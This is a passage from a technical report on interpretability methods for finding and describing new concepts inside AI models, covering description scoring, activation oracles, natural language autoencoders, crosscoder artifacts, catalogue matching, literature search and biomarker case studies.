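The obvious remedy is to score each feature on several draws and average the results. If one draw has reliability r, and the draws are independent, the average of n draws has reliability:

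nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Reaching 0.75 takes about 14 draws when starting from 0.18 and about 40 when starting from 0.07. Fourteen draws for all 16 million features would cost $1.3 million, so it makes more sense to narrow the list first. If 1% of the features are more active in successful proofs than in failed ones, scoring those 160,000 on 14 draws would cost about $13,000.

### Describing what a feature does to the output

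The passages that activate a feature may have no obvious pattern even when its effect on the model's writing is clear. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made Gemma 2 9B produce words associated with reputation, although its detection score was only 0.6. Describing such a feature from its effect only requires reading the output, while describing it from its inputs means working out every situation in which the model is about to mention reputation.

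To compute an intervention score, researchers strengthen a feature while the model writes, show the resulting text to a scoring model, and measure how much more probable the text makes the feature's description. If the scoring model gives the description a probability of 1% after ordinary text and 4% after altered text, the score is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. Strengthening almost any feature enough makes the model repeat itself, which makes the feature easy to describe, so comparisons are fair only at a fixed strength.

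Features in a trained autoencoder scored higher on this test than random ones. Features that scored badly on fuzzing tended to do slightly better on intervention. This is encouraging for a search, because a candidate that looks like noise under fuzzing may have a clear effect under intervention.

### Agents that run their own experiments

An agent can test its guess about what a feature represents, which a model that only reads 40 fixed passages cannot do. For example, it can write a passage that uses "suppose" without a contradiction, run it through the network and see whether the feature is active. MAIA, which Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, used this approach on neurons in vision models and revised its description after each experiment.

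Later agents have investigated language models. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) gave agents five tools that read or altered a model's internals and five that did not, and had them look for information that the model had learned not to reveal. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) described InterpAgent, which coordinates several specialised agents. One extracts autoencoder features and picks out those that mark each category of text, another explains them, and the system then tests and refines the explanations. In a mathematics project, the categories could be accepted and rejected proofs.

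An agent makes many model calls for each feature, so researchers need to know whether its experiments improve the description. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares a research agent that chooses its own experiments with a simpler version, in which Claude Opus 4.1 receives a fixed set of results and writes its description in a single pass. The set includes results from patching experiments, which replace some of a model's activations with those from another prompt. Before paying for agents, a project should try the single pass on a sample of its own features.

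Agents are also hard to grade. Grading is easiest on parts of a network that people have already explained, but the model behind the agent may have been trained on those explanations. Good results on such parts are therefore weak evidence that an agent could describe something unfamiliar.

### Models that turn activations into text

Another approach trains a language model to take activations as input, so that researchers can ask about them in ordinary language. Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced this task as LatentQA and trained a model to answer questions about another model's hidden instructions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) broadened the training to about a million examples, adding yes-or-no questions about a text and predictions of the words before or after a passage.

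An oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the researchers add the vector they want to ask about, v, to the placeholder's own activations, h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v ÷ ‖v‖

This gives the added vector the same length as h. If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 2), the added vector is (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9). The length of v makes no difference, so researchers can feed in whole activations, differences between activations or a single feature's direction. For Qwen3-8B, an open model, training took the equivalent of 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor, so a small group could afford it.

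Given activations from models with a secret word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. Oracles were also tested on questions about fictional people whom a model had learned about in training, using a prompt that gave only the person's name. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, up from 5% before the oracles were trained.

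Natural language autoencoders dispense with the question-and-answer examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One turns activations into a short text, and the other has to recover the activations from the text alone. If h is the original vector, z is the text and AR(z) is the reconstruction, training minimises:

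‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, which brings explained variance to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula doesn't require the text z to be readable, so the researchers also penalise it for drifting too far from the style of the summaries.

The method can reveal information that is missing from a model's direct answers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every phrasing of the question, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so a stronger model can infer these things without the descriptions.

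Their mathematics test is closer to the present task. Qwen3-8B had to answer each problem immediately with a number, and a judge checked whether the description of its activations just before the answer mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. Results improved early in training and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that techniques may contribute too little to reconstruction, so other details displace them in the descriptions. A mathematics project should therefore use a test like this one to decide when to stop training.

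A candidate found by contrasting proofs is a difference between activations, which these systems don't usually take as input. Activation oracles have handled such differences without being trained on them. When Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle the difference in activations between a model and a version trained on bad advice, it helped an agent identify the subject of the advice. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies whether natural language autoencoders can also describe differences. It also reports that an autoencoder trained for one model works on lightly retrained versions with little loss, so one autoencoder could serve a family of theorem provers.

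### Invented explanations and the checks against them

All of these systems can produce fluent text that is wrong. Activation oracles often guess, and Karvonen and colleagues did not train them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the problems that make them hard to use. Natural language autoencoders make false claims about the original text at a substantial rate that stays about the same throughout training. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

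Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found several signs that a claim is more likely to be true:

- It concerns the theme of the passage and not a name, quotation or other specific detail.
- It also appears in descriptions of the activations at nearby tokens.
- Deleting it from the description makes the reconstruction worse, although this sign is unreliable for single claims.

Training can also reduce false claims. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 rounds at the end of training in which a judge rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions considerably more accurate and did little harm to the other results, except that it lowered sensitivity to steering. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

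But these checks apply to statements about a text that anyone can read. A claim that the model is using a certain idea is about the model, so it can't be checked against the text. An oracle might also recover the passage's words from the activations and answer from those, as any reader could. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises the further possibility that the describing model draws on its own knowledge.

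Researchers can control for both by asking the same questions twice more, once of a model that reads the proof but not the activations, and once with activations from an unrelated proof. If the answers are equally good without the right activations, the activations contributed nothing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) concerns oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention an idea does not show that the idea is absent.

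Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal. Recovering the activations from the text shows that the text contains enough information to identify them, but not that it describes what they do. A library's shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its plot. On this argument, a high explained variance does not ensure that any sentence in the description is true.

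Some researchers prefer to test explanations by intervention. In their example, a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An analysis suggests that the model first represents Texas. To test this, they replace the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answers "Sacramento". The explanation predicted this change, and a different answer could have refuted it.

Natural language autoencoders allow a version of this test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to say that even numbers would lose a reward instead of earning one. They converted both versions to activations and steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference, and it gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but say it may not be a belief about rewards, since the edit could work as an added instruction. For finding concepts, it is enough that the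 state affects the choice. Researchers could delete a supposed idea from the description of a proof attempt, steer with the difference, and see whether Lean accepts fewer proofs than after an unrelated deletion of similar size.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, get from activations to words without a second model. Their Jacobian lens calculates which tokens an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. They measure how a small change at one layer would alter the final layer, then average the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts. The averaging produces a matrix, J. Multiplying J by the activations, h, gives an estimate of their effect on the final layer, and the model's own output matrix, W, turns that into a score for every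 token:

scores = W · norm(Jh)

Here norm is the rescaling the model normally applies before its output. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words the model is ready to use. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, these words have included assessments the model didn't write out, such as that the code it was reading had a bug. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the part of the activations that a few such words can account for. When the J-space is suppressed, a model still writes fluently but does worse at more complex internal reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to a deliberate plan, which people can describe, and the rest of the activations to the adjustments that keep people upright, which they can't describe.

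The lens would make a good early filter, because applying it to a candidate takes only two matrix multiplications and requires no written description. If a candidate closely matches one token's direction, there is already a word for it. But the basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which excludes concepts like "proof by contradiction". Its results are also mostly unreadable in the first third of a model's layers.

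Most of a model's features lie outside the J-space, but new concepts may not be among them. If complex reasoning depends on representations tied to words, a new idea that the model reasons with might appear as an unusual combination of familiar words. A candidate outside the J-space might be an automatic skill, like parsing a sentence, which could be harder to teach. A search should therefore keep unusual combinations of words as well as candidates for which the lens finds no words.

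### Why a good score favours known concepts

The models that write and score descriptions can use only words they know. A description score therefore measures how well existing language predicts a feature, which favors familiar concepts. Researchers who kept the best-described features, as they would for most other purposes, would probably discard the new concepts first. Schut and colleagues argue that earlier attempts to learn from AlphaZero were similarly limited because analysts viewed its knowledge through human concepts. For example, analysts who studied its games by hand noticed that it tended to advance pawns near the edge of the board.

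A description can score highly even when the concept is new. The concept may be a combination of familiar ideas that a sentence can describe, or the description may only name a topic that occurs with it. If a model uses a new technique only on graph-colouring problems, "graph colouring" will predict the feature's activity well without mentioning the technique. Testing the description on graph-colouring proofs where the feature is inactive would reveal this.

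A low score is harder to interpret, because the feature may be noise, the description may be poor, or the concept may be new. Paulo and colleagues used passages of 32 tokens, which are probably a cause of poor descriptions. An idea that organises a whole proof won't be visible in so short an extract, and they expected to miss such features. Before treating a low score as interesting, researchers should average it over several draws and try longer passages, a description of the feature's effects, and an agent or oracle.

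### A rule for sorting candidates

Causal effect, recurrence and description score are more informative together than separately. One reasonable rule is:

1. If removing a candidate does no more harm to the model's proofs than removing random directions, set it aside.
2. If it does more harm and has a high description score, treat it as probably known.
3. If it does more harm, has a low score and recurs across training runs, investigate it first.
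4. If it does more harm and has a low score but appears in only one run, repeat the removal test on new lemmas before spending more on it.

Researchers would calculate the other two measures first, because the removal test is practical only for a shortlist. Here are four hypothetical candidates from a dictionary trained five times. The model is tested on 200 lemmas, and removing a random direction lowers the share it proves by one percentage point.

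| Candidate | Fall after removal | Training runs in which it appears | Detection score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 points | 5 of 5 | 0.93 | Probably known |
| B | 12 points | 4 of 5 | 0.58 | Investigate first |
| C | 1 point | 5 of 5 | 0.56 | Set aside |
| D | 11 points | 1 of 5 | 0.60 | Repeat the test |

Candidate A's description is "induction on the number of vertices", a standard technique, so researchers can add the candidate to their set of vectors for known concepts. A specialist should skim the descriptions in this group for unexpected combinations, which takes seconds per candidate.

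Candidate B affects the model's behavior and recurs, but nobody can yet describe it. Researchers would confirm the effect on new lemmas and then try the other ways of describing it. If an agent finds a familiar phrase that scores 0.9, B is grouped with A. If every attempt fails, B goes on to the novelty tests with its strongest passages in place of a description.

Recurrence is not enough to show that a candidate is useful. Candidate C, like the features that autoencoders found in random networks, may turn up in every run only because it reflects the structure of text, without helping the model prove anything. Archiving it is better than deleting it, because the removal test can miss a concept that the model represents in several places.

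Candidate D may be a rare concept that the other four runs missed, or its result may be luck, since about 12 in 1,000 features with no effect would show a fall this large. In a second test on 800 new lemmas, a fall of that size would be very unlikely to happen by chance. If the effect persists, D should get the same treatment as B.

The cutoffs are arbitrary, and nobody appears to have tried this rule on a language model. Researchers could test it with a mathematical technique published after the describing model's training data ended but before the theorem prover's did. People know the technique, so they can recognise its feature, but the describing model has no name for it. If the rule groups that feature with B, it can pick out at least one concept that the describing model lacks. If the rule groups it with C, it would probably also miss a concept that is new to everyone.

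## Testing whether a concept is new

A candidate that affects a model's proofs and is hard to describe may still be an old idea that the describing model failed to recognise. Researchers should find out whether the idea is new, and to whom, before asking mathematicians to learn it.

### New to whom, and in what sense

An idea can be new to one expert, to a profession or to the written record. To test whether it is new to one expert, researchers can set problems that call for the idea, which might take an afternoon. To test a profession, they need a random sample of specialists. If none of 30 uses the idea, probably fewer than 10% of the profession do. To test the written record, they need to search the literature.

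These tests can give different results. The solutions to Erdős's problems that GPT-5 found were already in print, but the mathematician who runs the list of problems did not know of them. Practitioners also know things that nobody has written down. For teaching, it matters most whether a concept is new to the profession, because a forgotten idea is still worth learning. Anyone who claims a discovery must also search the written record.

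People also use the word "discovery" for quite different findings:

- A missing label is a known category that a database fails to record for some item, such as a protein with a well-known motif that nobody has entered.
- A new fact is a true statement made of existing concepts, such as that a familiar blood measurement predicts a disease.
- A new concept is an idea that lets people solve cases they could not solve before.

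It also matters whether a finding comes from what the model learned in training or from data that researchers showed it later. If a simple calculation on that data gives the same result, the data was enough. Training contributed something if the result disappears when researchers scramble the model's parameters.

### Why the chess score does not carry over

The chess filter compared how well directions from AlphaZero's games and directions from human games could rebuild a concept vector. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so the two sets were separate samples of play. A language model is trained on human text, so there is no such separation.

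If a layer has 4,096 numbers, a few hundred thousand tokens of varied human text will almost certainly produce activations with 4,096 independent directions, which is enough to rebuild any vector exactly. Every candidate would then get a novelty score of at most zero. Using fewer directions avoids this, but the score would mostly reflect which ideas are more common in the model's writing than in people's.

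A deeper problem is that activations on human text are still the model's activations. In the earlier example, notes from 10,000 doctors jointly reveal a link between a rash and later heart trouble. A network that had learned the link might represent it whenever it processed a note about the rash. The chess score would then treat the concept as human, even though the doctor who wrote the note knew nothing about the link.

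Someone comparing machine-written proofs with human ones could also easily mistake a formatting habit for a new concept. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses autoencoder features to describe how responses differ between language models. Some of the descriptions concern requests for more context, but others concern backticks, punctuation and corrupted characters.

### Comparing two models

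Comparing two models trained on the same human text is more promising, such as a theorem prover before and after reinforcement learning. If the later model has a feature that the earlier one lacked, the feature probably did not come directly from that text. Comparing saved versions from different points in training can show roughly when the feature appeared.

Comparing a weaker model with a stronger one is less informative, because the stronger model may have learned more from the same training text. In every case, the earlier or weaker model is only a stand-in for human knowledge, because it may have failed to learn something that was in its training text.

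Separate dictionaries for the two models would be hard to compare, since even two dictionaries for one model can share less than half their features. A crosscoder avoids this by training a single dictionary on both models at once. Its encoder takes in both models' activations for the same text and produces one list of strengths, f. Each feature has two directions, b for the base model and c for the model after further training (the tuned model). Leaving out a constant, the decoder computes:

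base reconstruction = Σ fⱼbⱼ

tuned reconstruction = Σ fⱼcⱼ

A feature that matters in only one model should have a direction of length close to zero in the other. Researchers therefore compare the lengths:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖c‖ − ‖b‖) ÷ max(‖c‖, ‖b‖))

A Δ of 1 means the feature has no direction in the base model, 0 means it has none in the tuned model, and 0.5 means its directions in the two models have equal length. If ‖c‖ is 2 and ‖b‖ is 1, Δ is 0.75. When the tuned model is a chat model, features with Δ above 0.9 count as "chat-only".

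### False "new" features and their correction

In early results, features separated clearly into base-only, shared and chat-only groups. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the training method could make a feature appear chat-only even when the base model also had it. The original crosscoders were trained with a penalty on each active feature, proportional to f × (‖b‖ + ‖c‖), which causes two kinds of error.

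The first is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a feature's direction from the model that uses it more weakly. Suppose a feature has strength 1 when active, and contributes 1 to the tuned model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's. The penalty is 1 per unit of length. Without a base direction, the squared error is 0.4² = 0.16. A direction of length 0.1 would reduce the error to 0.09 but add a penalty of 0.1, for a total of 0.19, and longer directions would raise the total further. So training sets the base direction to zero. In the tuned model, a direction of length 0.5 gives a total of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, which is lower than the error of 1 from leaving the feature out. Δ is therefore 1, although the base model has the same feature at 40% of the strength.

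The other error is latent decoupling. If both models represent a concept equally, the crosscoder can use either one shared feature with two directions of length 1, or a chat-only feature and a base-only feature with one direction of length 1 each. The penalty is 2 either way, so training doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that point in identical directions.

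They developed a check called latent scaling, which asks how much of a supposedly new feature is present in the base model's activations. For each model, they find the multiplier β that makes the feature's contribution, f × c, fit the activations, h, as closely as possible. The usual least-squares solution is:

β = Σ f(c · h) ÷ Σ f²‖c‖²

The sums run over many inputs. Dividing the base model's β by the tuned model's gives a ratio near 0 if the feature is specific to the tuned model and near 1 if both models have it. For example, with a single input, let f be 2 and c be (1, 0). If the base activations are (1, 3) and the tuned activations are (2, 3), β is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 for the base model and 4 ÷ 4 = 1 for the tuned model. The ratio is 0.5, so the feature is not new.

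To tell the two errors apart, they also calculate the ratio separately for what the crosscoder reconstructed and what it missed. A decoupled feature shows up in the reconstruction, and a shrunken one shows up in what the crosscoder missed.

Minder and colleagues tested this on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The original crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the check. Most chat-only features passed when the researchers used a version called BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with the TopK rule, applied across a batch of text. The researchers saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models tuned with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge.

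They also tested whether the features account for the difference between the two models' predictions. They added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half of the selected features with the highest Δ removed 50% of the difference over the first nine tokens measured, while adding the other half removed 6%. In the original crosscoder, ranking by latent scaling identified the features that reduced the difference most, but ranking by Δ did not.

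Anyone using a crosscoder to look for new concepts should therefore choose BatchTopK or run latent scaling on every candidate, and preferably do both. A feature that is new to a model is still usually familiar to people. The chat-only features in this study included ones for harmful requests, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own experiences. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mostly on the special tokens that separate a user's message from the model's reply.

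Minder and colleagues also say that their method cannot distinguish a feature learned during tuning from an older one that has started to respond to different inputs. Earlier research suggests that further training mostly adjusts abilities a model already has, so the feature will often be an older one. The method is also weak on long texts, such as proofs. Over full responses, what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the difference between the models as its features did.

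### Matching candidates against a catalogue

Checking a concept against a catalogue of known concepts is a more direct test of novelty, because the catalogue lists what people have already named. Biology has some of the best catalogues, and its models are a useful test case because many train on protein or DNA sequences instead of human writing.

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained autoencoders on the smallest version of ESM-2, a model that predicts missing amino acids in proteins. Each of the model's six layers yielded 10,240 features. Simon and Zou compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators mark binding sites, structural regions and other known parts of proteins.

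For each pair of feature and concept, they combined two measures. Precision is the share of the feature's active positions that carry the label, and recall is the share of the labelled material that the feature finds. The combined score is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Some good matches would have scored poorly on ordinary recall. One feature was active at two particular positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain tested, and nowhere else. These domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature's recall was only 0.011 and its F1 score about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised both scores to 1.

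A feature or neuron matched a concept only if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. Up to 2,548 features in a layer of ESM-2 passed, covering up to 143 concepts, whereas at most 46 individual neurons passed, covering 15. When the procedure was repeated with the model's parameters scrambled, no feature matched a biological concept, though hundreds responded to single amino acids. So ESM-2 had learned these concepts in training, and the matches were not just a property of the sequences shown to it.

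More than 80% of the features across the layers matched nothing in Swiss-Prot, but that does not make them new. One responds to the hexapeptide beta helix, a shape that biologists know but Swiss-Prot does not annotate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could describe many other features well enough to predict how strongly new proteins would activate them (the median correlation was 0.72), and its predictions were about as accurate for features that matched Swiss-Prot poorly as for those that matched it well.

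Catalogues are also small. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries as of 2025, because finding motifs by experiment is slow. The absence of a match is therefore only weak evidence that a candidate is new, though a match is good evidence that it is known.

This work has most clearly succeeded in finding missing labels. Simon and Zou noticed a protein that strongly activated a feature for the Nudix box, a known motif, but had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. All the other proteins that strongly activated the feature had the label. A different database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein contains the motif. Another feature suggested binding sites in a group of enzymes, but Simon and Zou say validating those sites would need further work.

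Reviewers on PREreview pointed out that simpler tools such as BLAST, which looks for similar sequences, could probably find such labels too. They also asked why the Nudix protein had been left unlabelled. If BLAST does find the label, the model's features weren't needed to find it.

A follow-up paper, *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025), compared features with more than 20 sources of annotation. It identified at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a classification of protein structures, and found 615 features that picked out consistent structures in proteins nobody had annotated. Some features mark finer patterns than existing databases do, which is the closest these studies come to a new concept. But such a pattern would meet the definition by transfer only if a biologist could use the finer distinction.

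The genome model Evo 2 is a similar case. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* describes training it on 9.3 trillion base pairs of DNA and finding features in it for known biological structures. One responds to prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. Biologists already knew about prophages, but the model learned the concept from DNA alone.

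An independent test shows why researchers should check a feature on new data before deciding what it represents. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) ran the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. It marked prophages clearly in some genomes but was noisy in others. Accuracy was measured by a correlation that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. The feature scored 0.636, a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best existing tool scored about 0.79.

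Lindsey and colleagues also scanned the genomes with classifiers built on several models and found 305 regions that at least two models flagged but the published annotations did not include. They reviewed each region by hand and judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 to be possible ones. Any real phages among these would be omissions from the annotations, but so far they are supported only by expert review, without laboratory confirmation. Because the classifiers had been shown labelled examples, these regions are not evidence of what the prophage feature can find.

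A mathematics project would have to build its own catalogue from vectors for known techniques and the theorems in Lean's libraries. The catalogue should include names for ideas at several levels of detail, because a candidate concept may match a special case of a technique better than the technique itself.

### Searching the literature and asking experts

A failed search is evidence that an idea is new only if the search would probably have found the idea had it already been known. Researchers can measure this by planting known ideas among the candidates, ideally obscure ones described in unfamiliar terms. If the search recognises 15 out of 20, it misses about a quarter of such ideas.

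Suppose researchers are 90% sure that a candidate is already known, and a search that catches 75% of known ideas finds nothing. The probability that the candidate is known and the search missed it is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, and the probability that it is new is 0.1, so the search raises the probability that it is new from 10% to 0.1 ÷ 0.325 = 31%. Suppose a panel of experts would then catch 60% of the known ideas that the search missed. If the panel also finds nothing, the probability that the candidate is known falls from 0.225 to 0.225 × 0.4 = 0.09 before rescaling, and the probability that it is new rises to 0.1 ÷ 0.19 = 53%.

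Experts should attempt problems that call for the candidate concept before they see a description of it. Ideas often seem obvious in hindsight, so experts who see the description first may wrongly think they already knew the concept. Researchers should also include problems that need known concepts, to tell whether experts fail because they don't know the candidate concept or because they find the whole set hard.

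Reading papers and questioning experts can establish whether somebody already has an idea. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) propose a way to estimate whether a research community is likely to think of a given idea. They used an AI model to break 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of method, then grouped these into 273 recurring "idea atoms". A possible research direction is a combination of these atoms.

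Each combination received two scores. Coherence is how likely its atoms are to appear together in a paper, as estimated by a small network trained on the existing papers. Availability is how well the combination fits what authors have worked on before, as estimated by a second network trained to match part of an author's atoms to the rest of that author's work. A combination's availability is the median score among its best-matching authors, so one unusually versatile researcher can't make an idea count as available to the field.

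They express both scores in standard deviations from the average and rank combinations by:

(1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

Suppose one combination scores 2 for coherence and −0.5 for unavailability, and another scores 1 for coherence and 2 for unavailability. The first ranks higher when β is 0, by 2 to 1, but the second ranks higher when β is 0.4, by 1.4 to 1.0.

To test the scores, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025, which left 191 atoms and 1,143,135 combinations of three. Papers from 2025 contained 2,424 combinations, of which 1,411 were strictly new, meaning that no earlier paper in the collection contained all three atoms. Artiles and colleagues checked how many of the 2,424 were among their top 10,000.

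| Weight on unavailability (β) | Combinations from 2025 found | Strictly new ones found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected by chance | 21 | 12 |

The method beats chance, but not by much on strictly new combinations. At its best setting, it found 40 of the 1,411, or 3%. The test also measures coherence better than availability. If a community is unlikely to think of an idea, the idea should not appear in the next year's papers, so this test can't confirm the most interesting predictions. Artiles and colleagues call the one-year test an early proxy.

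Another test used authors absent from the training data and, for each author, three atoms that the author had used in different papers but never together. With those atoms hidden, the network still matched authors to their combinations with a score of about 0.66, where guessing would score 0.5. This modest result suggests that availability measures more than who has published the most.

Claude Opus 4.7, asked directly for a novel combination 300 separate times, produced the equivalent of only about 57 distinct ideas, compared with 225 for the sampling method. Human raters gave the two methods' ideas the same average quality score, although there were only ten raters and ten ideas per method. Language models evidently tend to repeat the same few ideas when asked for new ones, which is a reason to look for new concepts inside them instead.

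For a candidate concept, availability could help to decide what to study first. Researchers would list the known ideas that its description combines and check whether any group of mathematicians works with all of them. A low score would not prove that the idea is new, since publications leave out private knowledge and failed projects. The method also handles only new combinations of existing atoms, so a concept that cannot be built from them would get no score at all. (Two of the authors co-founded Tiptree, a company that sells research-discovery tools and funded the work.)

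### Deriving a prediction and testing it

If a candidate concept represents something true that people have missed, it should lead to predictions they would not have made. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the best-known attempt at this outside games. The work was on Pleiades, a model that Prima Mente trained on human DNA, including fragments that circulate in the blood.

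Prima Mente had used the Pleiades model to build a classifier from the blood samples of 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and traced which features drove the classifier's decisions. Nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. Goodfire had expected methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, to dominate because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

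Goodfire tested the prediction that fragment length alone should help to detect the disease. Without using Pleiades, they calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, 2,478 in all. They kept the 11 that were consistently useful across repeated resampling of the 81 people and fitted a simple logistic regression to them. They then tried it on 25 people from another study. The table gives the chance that a patient scores higher than a healthy person. Guessing would give 0.5.

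| Measurements used | Score on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types that the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The result is encouraging, but the intervals overlap heavily, so 25 people are too few to show that fragment length is better than methylation. The final classifier did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it isn't detecting brain disease in general. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease, and says that tests on larger groups are under way.

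If the link between fragment length and Alzheimer's holds up, it is a new fact, not a new concept. Researchers already use fragment patterns to look for cancer, and *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* applies a similar approach to ageing in 1,446 people. Pleiades learned to represent fragment length in its general training, but the link to Alzheimer's came from the 81 blood samples. Anyone who had thought of measuring fragment lengths in those samples could have found it without the model. Interpretability helped researchers choose which of many possible measurements to try. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, but "major" is premature for a result tested on 25 people.

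*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* makes similar predictions. Nanobodies are small antibodies. In a model tuned to predict their resistance to heat, features pointed to several known stabilising parts and to amino acids whose role nobody had described. A laboratory could replace those amino acids and measure whether the nanobody becomes less stable. If it does, the experiment would again establish a new fact, that a particular part stabilises the molecule.

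HypotheSAEs, the method behind the study of news headlines and reader engagement, applies the same approach to collections of text. According to *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), a statistical model first selects the most predictive features. A language model then compares documents that strongly activate each feature with documents that don't activate it at all, and writes a hypothesis about the difference.

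The findings are new facts about the documents, such as what kind of headline attracts readers. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) notes that in its similar framework, the possible hypotheses come from training the autoencoder on outside text. So the features may draw on a model's general knowledge, but their connection to the outcome comes from the data being studied. The last step also favours familiar ideas, as machine-written descriptions generally do.

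Researchers can use the selection step to test whether a candidate is new by controlling for things they already know. Suppose Lean accepts 40% of proof attempts in which a candidate is active and 20% of those in which it is not, with 400 attempts in each group. Suppose also that induction appears in 300 of the first group and 100 of the second, and that attempts with induction succeed 50% of the time and those without it 10% of the time, whether or not the candidate is active. Induction then accounts for the whole difference between the groups, so the candidate is probably just a sign of induction.

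If a candidate survives this control, researchers can test its predictions in mathematics. Suppose its strongest examples suggest that lemmas of a certain form have unexpectedly short proofs. Researchers could collect 60 unproved lemmas, half of that form, and ask specialists which ones they expect to have short proofs. The theorem prover would then attempt them all, with Lean checking the results. Suppose it found short proofs for 24 of the 30 lemmas of that form and only 6 of the others, while the specialists' choices were no better than chance. The candidate would then have revealed something the specialists did not know, though this could be a new fact about those lemmas rather than a new concept. The prover's failure on the other 6 lemmas of that form would prove little, because a failed search does not rule out a short proof.

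## Putting a concept into words the model and people can share

The chess study didn't need language because a small diagram shows everything a player needs to know about a position. A grandmaster can study eight diagrams and form an idea without naming it. In most domains, examples are longer and harder to compare. If a mathematician needs two hours to read a proof, eight proofs take 16 hours, and the idea they share may occupy only a few lines of each. The mathematician needs someone to point to those lines and say what to look for.

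Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that existing words are often wrong for this purpose. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. For example, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron", whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. That name encourages people to assume that the network has the human concept of sentiment. A new name would remind them that the network's concept may differ in ways nobody has studied.

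They therefore propose coining words, or neologisms, for machine concepts. A useful word is neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys little. People could also combine a new word with other words in questions and instructions.

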